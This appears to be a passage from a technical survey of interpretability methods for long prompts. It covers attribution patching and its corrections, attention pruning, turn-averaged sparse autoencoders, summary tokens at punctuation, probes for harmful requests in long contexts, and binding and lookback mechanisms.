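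Summing scores can also rank a connection with small effects at many positions above one with a large effect at a single position. Haklay and colleagues compared sums with maximum values and found a difference of 17.5%, against 3.6% for the control. This matters when a fact is stated in only one token, so it helps to record the largest score in each chunk as well as the total.

### Estimating all patches at once

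Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces separate patching runs with an estimate from calculus. The model runs once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted one. A backward pass through the corrupted run then gives the gradient of the logit difference $M$ with respect to every internal vector, which measures how much $M$ would change if each entry changed slightly. The estimated effect of patching a vector $a$ is

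$$\hat{\Delta} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_a M,$$

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. If the clean vector is (3, 1), the corrupted one is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the estimate is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8.

These three passes give estimates for every head at every position and layer. Nanda estimates that, for a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this is about 30,000 times faster than patching each head at each position.

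The formula assumes that $M$ changes linearly between the corrupted vector and the clean one. In Nanda's experience, this approximation works fairly well for small pieces, such as the output of one head, but badly for whole residual stream vectors. Tracing usually starts with a map of whole vectors, but for long prompts the estimates for head outputs at each position are a safer starting point.

The gradient can also be close to zero where the real effect is large. Kramár and colleagues estimate the opposite patch, which puts corrupted vectors into the clean run. Suppose a head at the last position gives "Thursday" 99.97% of its attention in the clean run. If only the key at "Thursday" changes, this weight follows the S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-z})$, starting at $z = 8$. The corrupted key lowers $z$ to −2, so the weight falls to 12%. But the curve's slope at $z = 8$ is only 0.0003, so the straight-line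 estimate is a fall of 0.3 percentage points.

Researchers tracing a long prompt want to find the heads that attend almost entirely to one fact. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching ranked many important keys and queries in Pythia-12B far too low. Their correction recomputes the softmax exactly for each patched key or query and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all keys and queries together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

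A second error occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component adds 1.00 to the logit difference directly but subtracts 0.90 through later layers, its true effect is 0.10. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10%, as 0.99 instead of 0.90, reduces the estimated total to 0.01. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

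### How far to trust the estimates

Patching the highest-ranked components directly exposes any whose effect the estimate exaggerated, but it doesn't find those the estimate missed. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random subsets of the remaining components to put a statistical upper bound on the largest effect they could have overlooked. Their single prompt pairs all have fewer than twenty tokens, so how well this works on long documents is still an open question.

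Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimates with real patches in models of up to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1-8B, the average error on the five most important components was 20% of the range of true effects for the "John and Mary" task and 53% for factual recall. They trace most of the error to how the later network responds to the patch. If $\delta$ is the change in the vector and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, the largest missing term is

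$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

Adding this term, in five small steps along the path from one vector to the other, reduced the error to 3.5% on the first task but only to 49% on factual recall. A single step can increase the error, as it did in Pythia-410M, where the error rose from 22% to 47%.

In GPT-2 small, a known duplicate token head had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th in the estimates. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting an estimate only when the missing term is large relative to it. In Pythia-410M, this rule flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. The rule uses the same term as the one-step correction, so it should save computation mainly when the correction takes several steps.

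*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses real patches on a small sample of components to correct the estimates for the others. Given many prompts from one task, the method also learns the recurring error in each component's estimate. It was evaluated on controlled language tasks, and Zhang and Wang changed single tokens, so there is little evidence of how well either method works on natural documents.

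### Matching long documents token for token

Attribution patching, like ordinary patching, requires a matched second prompt, and it is hard to write one for a natural document. For example, changing "Thursday" to "Tuesday" in one sentence of a long email thread may contradict a later reference to "the day before Friday". Correcting that phrase makes the two prompts differ in more than the fact under study, and may also give them different lengths.

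Inserting an invented sentence into a real document avoids this problem, because nothing else in the text refers to that sentence. Researchers can then write two versions of it with equal length. But this is close to a needle-in-a-haystack test, and the model may handle a fact differently when the surrounding text builds on it.

Averaging over documents is also difficult because a given position, such as 4,312, has a different role in each one. Haklay and colleagues instead label spans of text by their role. For example, "war" is labelled as the subject in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", and the longer span "Black Plague" gets the same label in another prompt. They add up the scores of all connections between two labelled spans, then average the sums for each pair of labels across prompts. A language model can write and apply the labels, and circuits found with these labels reproduced the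 behaviour of the model being studied about as well as circuits found with human labels.

The labels have to cover the whole prompt and come in the same order every time, so the method suits forms, templated reports and chat transcripts better than novels or court judgments. Each prompt must also still line up with its counterfactual token for token, because the method subtracts one prompt's vectors from the other's.

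### Pruning attention links

Stream, the method of Rosser and colleagues, needs no second prompt. It searches for the few blocks of text that each part of the prompt attends to most strongly:

1. Divide the prompt into blocks of, say, 32 tokens.
2. For each reading block, divide the text into $k$ ranges and split each range in half. Score each half by the strongest match between a query in the reading block and a key in the first available block of that half.
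3. Keep the $k$ best halves and split them again, until each consists of a single block.
4. Run the model with attention limited to the chosen blocks, leaving the first three layers untouched. Search for the smallest $k$ at which the model still produces the same first two tokens of output.

Stream's memory use grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, and its running time grows only slightly faster. In a small reasoning model, it removed 97% to 99% of attention links on texts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. In needle-in-a-haystack tests with Gemma 3 1B, on prompts of up to 20,000 tokens, it removed 90% to 96% of links and the model still retrieved the needle.

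To see which links mattered for retrieval, Rosser and colleagues compared two levels of pruning on a 1,000-token prompt. The model found the needle when each reading block kept links to six blocks, but failed when each kept links to only three. The links present only in the six-block version suggest two routes from the needle to the output, one through two blocks in the middle of the prompt and one through the last few blocks. Knockout could test whether these blocks relay the information. Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims for the method, which leaves out the MLPs and the residual stream.

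The search scores each range by only one of its blocks, so it may discard a range whose important sentence is in another block. Because $k$ is fixed, it also prunes a much larger share of the text before late tokens than before early ones. With six blocks of 32 tokens, the search keeps 30% of the text before token 640 but only about 1% of the text before token 20,000. Rosser and colleagues found that stronger pruning made the model miss needles near the end of prompts longer than 8,000 tokens, which they attribute to the fixed $k$. The two-token criterion is also lenient, since a model can begin an answer correctly without the fact that completes it.

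*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further until its attention is sparse. This leaves less to prune, but a route found in the altered model may not exist in the original.

### Features for a whole turn

Attribution graphs grow with the prompt because every token has its own active features. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, give each turn of a conversation a single set of features instead. They average the residual stream over the tokens of a turn $T$,

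$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t,$$

and train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild this average from about 128 active features. Whatever differs from one token to the next tends to cancel out, while topic, style and tone remain.

They trained these autoencoders at four layers of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. For a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, the graph has about 5,000 nodes instead of 128,000. The reduction is larger for longer turns, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens in 20 turns would have about 10,000 nodes instead of 5 million. Even so, the full graph of one 14-turn conversation had 10.4 million edges, and they needed ordinary pruning to reduce that to about 110,000.

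To check the edges, Der and colleagues added a feature's direction to every token of one turn and measured the change in a second feature. They did this for the 40 strongest edges in each graph, using 300 conversations and three kinds of autoencoder, for 36,000 interventions. The sign of the change matched the edge almost every time. The size matched less well for turn-averaged features than for ordinary ones. The match also got worse as conversations grew from two turns to six, so the evidence for the graphs is weakest for the long conversations they are meant for.

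They also tested whether the graphs could connect a question to the relevant paragraph of a 12-paragraph system prompt. For all eight questions, the relevant paragraph's share of the attribution was higher than for a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For a multiplication question, the mathematics paragraph's share rose from 6.2% to 7.0%, while the paragraph about the assistant's identity had 20.2% under the neutral question. These graphs can show that a paragraph became more important, but picking the paragraph with the largest share could give the wrong one.

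Averaging works worst when a single token holds the fact. In a turn of 200 tokens, a feature with strength 10 at "Thursday" and 0 elsewhere averages 0.05, while a feature for "polite business email" with strength 1 throughout averages 1. The autoencoder is likely to keep the email feature and lose the "Thursday" feature. Der and colleagues acknowledge that averaging treats all tokens equally, although models sometimes concentrate information at a full stop or at the end of a name.

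The paper's own tests show that averaging features over a turn loses detail. A language model received descriptions of a turn's features and had to pick out the turn from ten candidates. It succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with the strongest features of individual tokens. However, the turn-averaged list was judged the more complete description of a turn's general character in 87.9% of comparisons. Turn-averaged graphs are therefore better for choosing which turns to examine than for finding a date or a name within them.

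### Many weak connections

All these methods discard effects below some cut-off, and in a long prompt the discarded effects can add up. Suppose twenty sentences about a character each add 0.04 to the logit difference, and the researcher ignores effects below 0.05. The map then shows none of these sentences, although together they contribute 0.8.

Attention weights can be very small in prompts this long. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) includes a heat map of how a question's tokens attend to a long prompt containing a needle. Its colour scale stops at 0.001 to make weak long-range links visible, although the largest weight is about 0.26. A small weight may still matter if the value vector is large or if many heads give the same token a similar weight.

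Redundant copies of a fact are harder to find than weak ones. When a prompt gives the same fact twice, blocking either copy alone may have no effect, and then any cut-off, however low, will discard both. The statistical limit that Kramár and colleagues calculate doesn't rule out such cases, because it applies to the largest single component and not to the combined effect of many.

Researchers should therefore also test the discarded connections, which they can do by blocking all of them at once while leaving the selected ones open. If the answer changes, either the cut-off excluded connections that the answer depends on, or the block itself disrupted the model. To help tell which, researchers can block the same number of connections from passages unrelated to the question. If only the first block changes the answer, they can divide the discarded connections into groups and block each group,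 then pairs of groups in case two of them carry copies of the same fact.

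## Finding where facts are stored before the question arrives

The causal mask prevents a question that follows a document from changing the document's vectors, so researchers can study where a fact is stored before any question appears. They need to distinguish three claims about a position: the fact can be decoded there, the position is sufficient for the answer, and the position is necessary for the answer.

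Suppose the document is "The meeting is on Thursday. Lena has booked a room", and a later question asks for the day. The model might store the day at the position of the first full stop.

| Claim about the full stop | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The day can be decoded there | Train a probe, a small classifier, to name the day from the full stop's vector | Whether the model uses this information |
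| It is sufficient | Replace the vectors at all other document positions with those from a "Tuesday" version, and check that the answer is still "Thursday" | Whether the model normally reads the day there |
| It is necessary | Replace only the full stop's vectors, and check that the answer is lost | Whether the full stop holds the whole fact or only part of it |

As with restoring and destroying, a position that holds one of two copies of a fact can be sufficient but not necessary, and a position that holds one part of a sum can be necessary but not sufficient. The replacement should cover every layer, because if it covers only one, heads in later layers can read "Thursday" again and restore the day at the full stop.

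### The state of an entity

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether models track changes described in a text. They fine-tuned BART and T5, which encode a whole text before generating a continuation, on two kinds of text. The Alchemy texts list the contents of several beakers, as in "the first beaker has 2 green", and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The TextWorld texts come from an adventure game in which a player moves objects between rooms and containers. The researchers then froze the models and trained linear probes to read the final state.

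For each beaker in Alchemy, the probe received the average of the vectors for the words that described the beaker's initial contents. With T5, it identified the final contents correctly for 75.5% of beakers. This is only modestly better than assuming that no beaker had changed, which was right for 62.7%, or using a probe on an untrained network with random weights, which was right for 64.9%. The difference is clearer for whole texts, since the T5 probe got every beaker right in 14.3% of them, while assuming no change never did.

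In Alchemy, a beaker's state was encoded mostly in the words describing that beaker. Single-token probes worked best on those words, especially the colour. On another beaker's description, they barely beat the 32.4% accuracy of always guessing the most common final state. In TextWorld, it mattered much less which tokens the probe read. With T5, the probe was right for 94.6% of entities when it read their own mentions, and for 93.2% when it read mentions of another entity chosen at random. It did slightly better on an entity's last mention than on its first.

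Li and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect the text the model generates. They took two texts about the same beakers, one ending with an instruction to empty the first beaker and the other the second. They then copied the encoded description of the second beaker from the second text into the encoding of the first, which should then describe both beakers as empty. With T5, 75.4% of the generated instructions made sense if both beakers were empty, compared with 37.9% without the replacement. With BART, 57.7% did, compared with 20.4%. Replacing those few vectors was therefore often enough to change the state on which the model's instructions were based.

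The locations do not carry over directly to models with a causal mask. The encoders of BART and T5 let early words attend to later ones, so an instruction at the end can change the vectors of a beaker's description at the start. In a causal model, those vectors can only hold the beaker's initial contents. In an example from Li and colleagues, a key lies in a chest until the text reads "You pick up the key", which empties the chest without mentioning it. A causal model cannot store the chest's new state at the earlier mention of the chest, so it has to store it at "key" or later, or work it out when a question arrives.

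### Sentiment at commas and full stops

The end of a clause is a natural place to store information about the clause, because it is the first position that can attend to every word in it. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that models gather information about sentiment there, and named this pattern the summarization motif.

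One of their tasks describes two people, one who loves parties and another, John, who hates them. Both are then invited to a gala, and the prompt ends with "John feels very". The researchers measured the logit difference between "excited" and "nervous" in Pythia-2.8b. The heads that retrieved John's attitude attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties", and less to its words.

To compare the comma with the words, they patched in value vectors from a prompt with the opposite attitudes:

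- Patching the whole phrases, including the commas, lowered the logit difference by 75%.
- Patching only the words before the commas lowered it by 38%.
- Patching only the commas lowered it by 37%.

So the commas carried about as much information as all the words before them, though neither carried all of it. Tigges and colleagues froze the attention weights during this test because the model might otherwise have stopped attending to the altered commas. The test measured what attention heads copied from the commas, but not whether the commas also helped the heads find the right phrase.

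Reliance on the summaries seemed to grow with distance. In another version, each statement ended with a full stop and irrelevant text followed, such as a description of John's red hat. The ratio of the effect of patching the full stops to the effect of patching the phrases before them was 0.29 with no irrelevant text, 0.63 with 10 tokens of it, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. But 22 tokens is only about a sentence, and Tigges and colleagues call the result a first step. The ratio could also rise because the phrases matter less, even if the full stops don't matter more.

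The commas also mattered in natural text. The researchers took one-sentence film reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. They had already found a single direction in the residual stream that mostly captures sentiment, so they could erase just that component of a vector:

| Change | Fall in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the sentiment direction at every token | 71% | 62% |
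| Erase it only at commas | 18% | 82% |
| Replace each comma's vector with the average comma vector | 17% | 81% |
| Erase random directions at every token | under 1% | about 100% |

Tigges and colleagues conclude that commas carry nearly half of the sentiment the model uses, since accuracy fell by 18 points instead of 38. Measured by logit difference, the share is about a quarter. The commas clearly matter on either measure, even though many did not come at the end of an opinion. But sentiment is easy to summarise because a single number captures much of it, while a date or a name takes far more space to store.

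*Label Words Are Anchors* (2023) proposes a similar role for the labels in few-shot prompts, which give several solved examples before the new case. In "I loved it. Sentiment: positive", the label comes last, so it can gather information about the whole example. Researchers can test this with knockout by first blocking the labels from attending to their examples in early layers, then blocking the last position from attending to the labels in later layers. If the labels are anchors, each block should do more damage than blocking the same number of other tokens.

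### Rebuilding the text from one token

Some studies ask how much of the preceding text a single vector contains. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, combined one token's vectors from all layers and gave the result to a trainable copy of the model, which had to reconstruct everything before that token. They scored each token by

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i),$$

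where $e_i$ is the combined vector and $w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}$ are the preceding tokens. A low score means that the text was easy to recover. On fragments of Wikipedia, determiners such as "the" and punctuation marks had the lowest scores in OPT, Phi and Llama models, and nouns had some of the highest.

This tests only decoding. The decoder is itself a language model, so it may extract information that the original model's attention heads cannot use. To show that these tokens matter, Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted them from the input. On BABILong-4k, which hides facts in long irrelevant text, removing punctuation lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 37.3% to 32.2%, and that of Llama-3-8B from 38.8% to 35.9%. Removing articles made almost no difference to Llama-3-8B, which scored 38.9%, although determiners had been among the easiest tokens to decode from. Deletion also changes the text,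 so a model may do worse because sentence boundaries are missing, whether or not it stores anything at full stops.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how much of the preceding text can be recovered from a full stop's vector. They took this vector at five depths in each of seven open models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 27B. For each depth, they trained a separate six-layer transformer to write out the text from that vector alone, and counted an output as correct only if every word matched. The outputs were always correct for simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet". Accuracy was typically above 85% for lists of three to five nouns, and above 50% for sentences with more varied syntax.

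To find out how one vector can hold both the words and their order, they approximated it by a sum over the words:

$$E \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b.$$

Here $f_i$ represents a word and $r_i$ its place, and the product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. "Spy" in second place therefore adds a different term from "spy" in fifth place. The approximation worked best when $r_i$ counted a word's place from both ends of the sentence, and less well when it encoded the word's grammatical role. The researchers could also replace a word by subtracting its term from the vector and adding the term for another word in the same place. Reading the edited vector gave the intended new sentence almost as often as reading an unedited one gave the original.

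McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that reconstructing a sentence from the information stored at its full stop does not show that the language model uses that information, because a separate network does the reconstructing. They therefore ran a stricter test on GPT-OSS-20b. They replaced its vectors for the input tokens at every layer with approximations of this kind and let the model itself answer. On six tasks, including arithmetic, running code and turning sentences into the passive, its accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal. The replacement worked best when the approximation at each token included all earlier tokens.

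A follow-up test suggests that the model still gets a word mainly from the word's own position. When the researchers changed which word the vectors represented, editing only that word's position worked almost as well as editing every position that held a trace of it. But when they changed a word's place in the structure, such as moving "polite" from the object to the subject, editing one position was much less effective. So a full stop can contain a readable copy of a name even if the model hardly uses that copy. The inputs were short, and in the language tasks the instruction came first, so the model could prepare for the task while reading the sentence.

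### Removing punctuation by zeroing

Chauhan and Geiger (2024) reported in *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens* that this model gathers crucial information about facts and rules at full stops. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) then compared GPT-2 small with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. A typical prompt was "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", and the possible answers were true, false and unknown. The published version, *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (2026), adds that fine-tuning raised all three models from near-chance accuracy to between 93% and 96%.

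To test necessity, the researchers set the vectors at the full stops and the question mark to zero after one layer. To test sufficiency, they kept these vectors and set all others to zero. They repeated both tests at each layer.

| Model | Layers where punctuation was sufficient | Layers where it was both sufficient and necessary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7 to 11 | Five of twelve |
| DeepSeek | First and last | First |
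| Gemma | 12, 15 and 17 | None |

The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence about stored facts than it seems, because much of it depends on the question mark. That token alone was sufficient and necessary in layer 4 and in the last five layers. It comes after the question, so it cannot show what the model had stored before the question. It is also the last token in the example prompt. If the model produces its answer there, the question mark must be sufficient at the end of the network, as the last position is in any patching map.

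The full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4. In layer 7, accuracy was high when they were the only tokens left, and Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information moves from them to the question mark in that layer. This is hard to reconcile with the causal mask, because full stops before the question hold no information about it, and the intervention erases the question everywhere else. Unless the prompts also have a full stop after the question, a model that still answers correctly must be guessing from the facts and rules alone.

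In another experiment, they got better evidence by copying the vector at the first full stop from one prompt into another and asking about the sentence it came from. In GPT-2, the success rate peaked at layer 4. In DeepSeek, it was about 20% at most layers but jumped to about 60% at layer 4. When they instead copied the vectors at the words of the first sentence, the success rate started high and fell, with much of the drop coming by layer 4 in both models. Together, these results suggest that information moves from the sentence to its full stop in the early layers. In Gemma, however, copying the vector at the full stop had almost no effect.

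### Whether zeroing is a fair test

A zero vector removes much more than the fact under study. Suppose a full stop has the vector (10, 3, 2), where the first number marks it as a full stop, the second is the sentiment of the sentence, and the third is the topic. The average full stop is (10, 0, 0). The common interventions then give these results:

| Intervention | New vector | What changes |
|---|---|---|
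| Set to zero | (0, 0, 0) | Everything |
| Replace with the average full stop | (10, 0, 0) | Sentiment and topic |
| Erase the sentiment direction | (10, 0, 2) | Sentiment |
| Copy from a sentence with the opposite sentiment | (10, −3, 2) | Sentiment, which is now reversed |

After zeroing, later heads can no longer identify the position as a full stop. If it served as an attention sink, as Ferrando and Voita found for the first full stop in Llama 2, the heads that attended to it may now attend to something else. Accuracy could then collapse even if the full stop held no facts. GPT-2 also keeps positional information in the residual stream, so zeroing deletes that too. DeepSeek and Gemma apply rotary encoding inside the attention heads, so zeroing doesn't remove it. The same intervention may therefore do more damage to GPT-2 for reasons unrelated to summaries.

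The GPT-2 results show a sign of such disruption. At layer 4, accuracy was high when only the question mark kept its vector, but it fell as the researchers restored the vectors of more of the other tokens, apart from the full stops. They suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. Whatever the cause, restoring more of the model's normal vectors made it less accurate, so its behaviour with only some of them is a poor guide to how it normally works.

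Zeroing can also miss a position that matters, because it can trigger self-repair. The published version notes this and gives it as a reason for testing both necessity and sufficiency. But a failed sufficiency test is just as ambiguous, since a model may fail with nearly all of its vectors set to zero even though the remaining ones contain the answer. Unless the position tested is where the model gives its answer, a successful test is more informative, because random damage rarely produces correct answers.

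Zeroing is therefore a reasonable first check, but not a fair test of whether punctuation stores facts. Swapping in vectors from a matched prompt is better, and where no matched prompt exists, using the average vector disrupts the model less than zeroing. The evidence for summary tokens is strongest for sentiment in Pythia, where several of these gentler methods give the same result. The difference between GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma may be real, since it also appears when researchers copy the vectors at full stops between prompts. But these models differ in size, training data, fine-tuning method and architecture, so the comparison cannot show what causes the difference.

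### Where a probe should read a long prompt

A probe that reads only one position can find only what the model has moved there. If summaries are partial and vary between models, a probe on the last token of a long document may miss a detail from the middle. A probe can instead score every token and combine the scores, but how well this works depends heavily on how it combines them.

Suppose a probe gives each of the 20 tokens of a harmful request a score of 10, and every other token −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average score is 1.2, so a threshold of 0 detects the request. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses the request. Learned attention weights help, but only up to a certain prompt length. If each harmful token gets 3,000 times the weight of any other, the request receives 99.9% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 6% in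 the long one, where the weighted average is about −0.3 and the probe still misses the request.

Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms as prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens sets off the alarm about 0.1% of the time, while one of 900,000 tokens almost always does.

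Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found both problems when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes read the vectors from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They made long prompts by combining short requests with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. They placed the harmful requests at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. They trained the probes only on short prompts, except where noted in the table, and always set the alarm thresholds on short prompts.

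| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest point of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest-scoring token for each probe head | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in any 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

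The 10-token window is short enough that the rest of the prompt can't dilute a request, but long enough that a single odd token has less influence than it would on a maximum. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of the attacks when asked directly to classify the prompts, and had a false-alarm rate of 0.7%.

The exact ranking of the designs is less certain than the finding that the plain average fails. Results varied with the probes' random starting values, especially for probes that take a maximum. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies of each design and kept the copy that did best on validation data. The differences between their best designs were not statistically significant over all the kinds of prompt they tested.

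A short window suits facts that occupy a few neighbouring tokens, such as a harmful request. An average is better for properties of the whole text, such as its tone or language. The state of an entity is harder to find, because the decisive sentence may not name the entity. For example, a probe for whether the chest is empty could read every mention of "chest" in a causal model and still be wrong, because the information that the key is gone is available only at a later token.

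## Finding how the model picks out the right fact

A model that has stored several facts of the same kind still has to find the one needed to answer a question. For example, in the prompt "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" all four foods and drinks are plausible answers, so the model needs something that marks "Tim" and "tea" as belonging together. Researchers call this link binding.

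### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model labels each pair and adds the label to the vectors of both members. They call the label a binding ID. In the example, "Ann" and "ale" would share ID 0, and "Tim" and "tea" would share ID 3. The vectors for the fourth pair would then be

$$z_{\text{Tim}} = f_E(\text{Tim}) + b_E(3), \qquad z_{\text{tea}} = f_A(\text{tea}) + b_A(3),$$

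where $f$ represents the word and $b$ the label. To answer the question, the model looks for the item whose label matches that of "Tim".

Most of their experiments used LLaMA-30B and prompts that place two people in the capitals of two countries, then ask which city one of them lives in. They first replaced the vectors at one country, in every layer, with those of a country from another prompt, and kept the vectors at the other positions fixed. The model then answered that the person paired with the old country lived in the new country's capital. In the running example, the equivalent would be to replace the vectors at "tea" with those of "gin" from the fourth pair of another list, and the model would then answer that Tim loves gin.

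A second test altered the rotary encoding so that the two names' vectors appeared to have swapped positions. The answers hardly changed, so the model wasn't simply pairing each name with the nearest country.

In the third test, Feng and Steinhardt changed the labels directly. They averaged the difference between vectors in second pairs and those in first pairs over 500 samples. Averaging cancels the differences between words and leaves the difference between the two labels. Adding this difference to the first item's vector and subtracting it from the second's swaps their labels. The accuracies below count the original pairing as correct.

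| Change | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's labels | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97% to 98% | 100% |

Swapping one set of labels reversed the pairing, and swapping both restored it. This is strong evidence that the labels cause the pairing, at least in these prompts.

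Labels taken from one task can also work in another. On the capitals task with three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, the task's own labels gave 88% accuracy, labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and labels from a task with longer, biographical attributes gave 47%. Mixtures of labels often worked too, although the model confused two pairs when their labels were too similar. The interventions were more effective in larger Pythia and LLaMA models. Binding IDs are common, but Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

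### Addresses and pointers

Shared labels let the model represent a pair, but the model must also get the word "tea" to the last position. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism for this, called a lookback. The model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier position beside the payload, which is the information the model will need. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later position where the model will need the payload. An attention head forms its query from the pointer and its key from the address. When the two match, the head's OV part copies the payload to the later position.

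In the induction circuit, by contrast, the model copies a token's identity to only one place, the position after it.

Prakash and colleagues studied stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The question asks what one of them believes a container holds. The reference information in these stories is an ordering ID, which records whether a character, container or drink came first or second. Applied to the list of four, their account has these steps:

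1. While processing the list, the model copies the label "fourth name" from "Tim" to the position of "tea". That position also holds the label "fourth item".
2. When "Tim" appears in the question, the model retrieves the label "fourth name" and moves it to the last position.
3. A head at the last position uses "fourth name" as a pointer, finds the matching address at "tea", and copies "fourth item". This is the binding lookback.
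4. "Fourth item" now serves as a pointer itself. In a later layer, another head uses it to find "tea" and copies the word. This is the answer lookback.

The experiments used 80 stories whose questions Llama-3-70B-Instruct had answered correctly. In one test, the right answer for the original story was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. The counterfactual story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so its answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the vector at the last position from the counterfactual run into the original run. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the vector already held the answer itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. "Beer" was the wrong answer for both stories, so the vector must have held a reference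 to a place in the story, which later layers used to find the drink.

This resembles Variengien and Winsor's request-patching, in which middle layers at the last position held a question that later layers answered from a different text. The lookback experiment also shows what form part of that question takes.

Prakash and colleagues needed different patches to find the other parts of the mechanism. To find the addresses, they patched the drinks' positions with vectors from a version that told the same events in reverse order. In layers 33 to 38, this made the model give the other drink. To find where the references came from, they patched the characters and containers in layers 20 to 34 while holding the drinks' vectors fixed. Otherwise the address and the pointer would both have changed and still matched, so the patch would have appeared to do nothing.

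The same problem appeared when the researchers added sentences about whether one character could see the other's actions. Patching those sentences changed the answer in layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch changed the answer alone, but patching both together did. This is what one would expect if the sentences held an address and the later tokens a pointer, because changing only one of them breaks the match. It is less clear what the payload contains here, since the possibilities can't be told apart in stories with two characters.

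Ordering IDs are compatible with the earlier finding that moving the names had almost no effect, because Feng and Steinhardt moved the vectors after the model had computed them. If the label "second" is part of a vector's content, it stays there when the vector's apparent position changes.

### Separating three signals with one prompt

With only two or three pairs, almost every pair is the first or the last in the list, where position is easiest to represent. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found three signals at the last position:

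- The positional signal refers to a place in the list, such as "the fourth group".
- The lexical signal refers to the word in the question, as in "the group that contains Tim".
- The reflexive signal refers directly to the answer, as in "the item tea". It is a pointer to "tea" and not yet the word itself.

All three normally lead to "tea", so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote a second prompt in which the three lead to different places in the first prompt.

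| | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They ran the counterfactual prompt, saved the vector at the last position just before the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the original run. The patched vector comes from a question about Ann, who is in the second group and loves pie. The model's new answer then shows which signal it followed:

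- "Jam" means the positional signal, because jam is in the second group of the original prompt.
- "Ale" means the lexical signal, because Ann loves ale there.
- "Pie" means the reflexive signal.
- "Tea" means that the patch had no effect.

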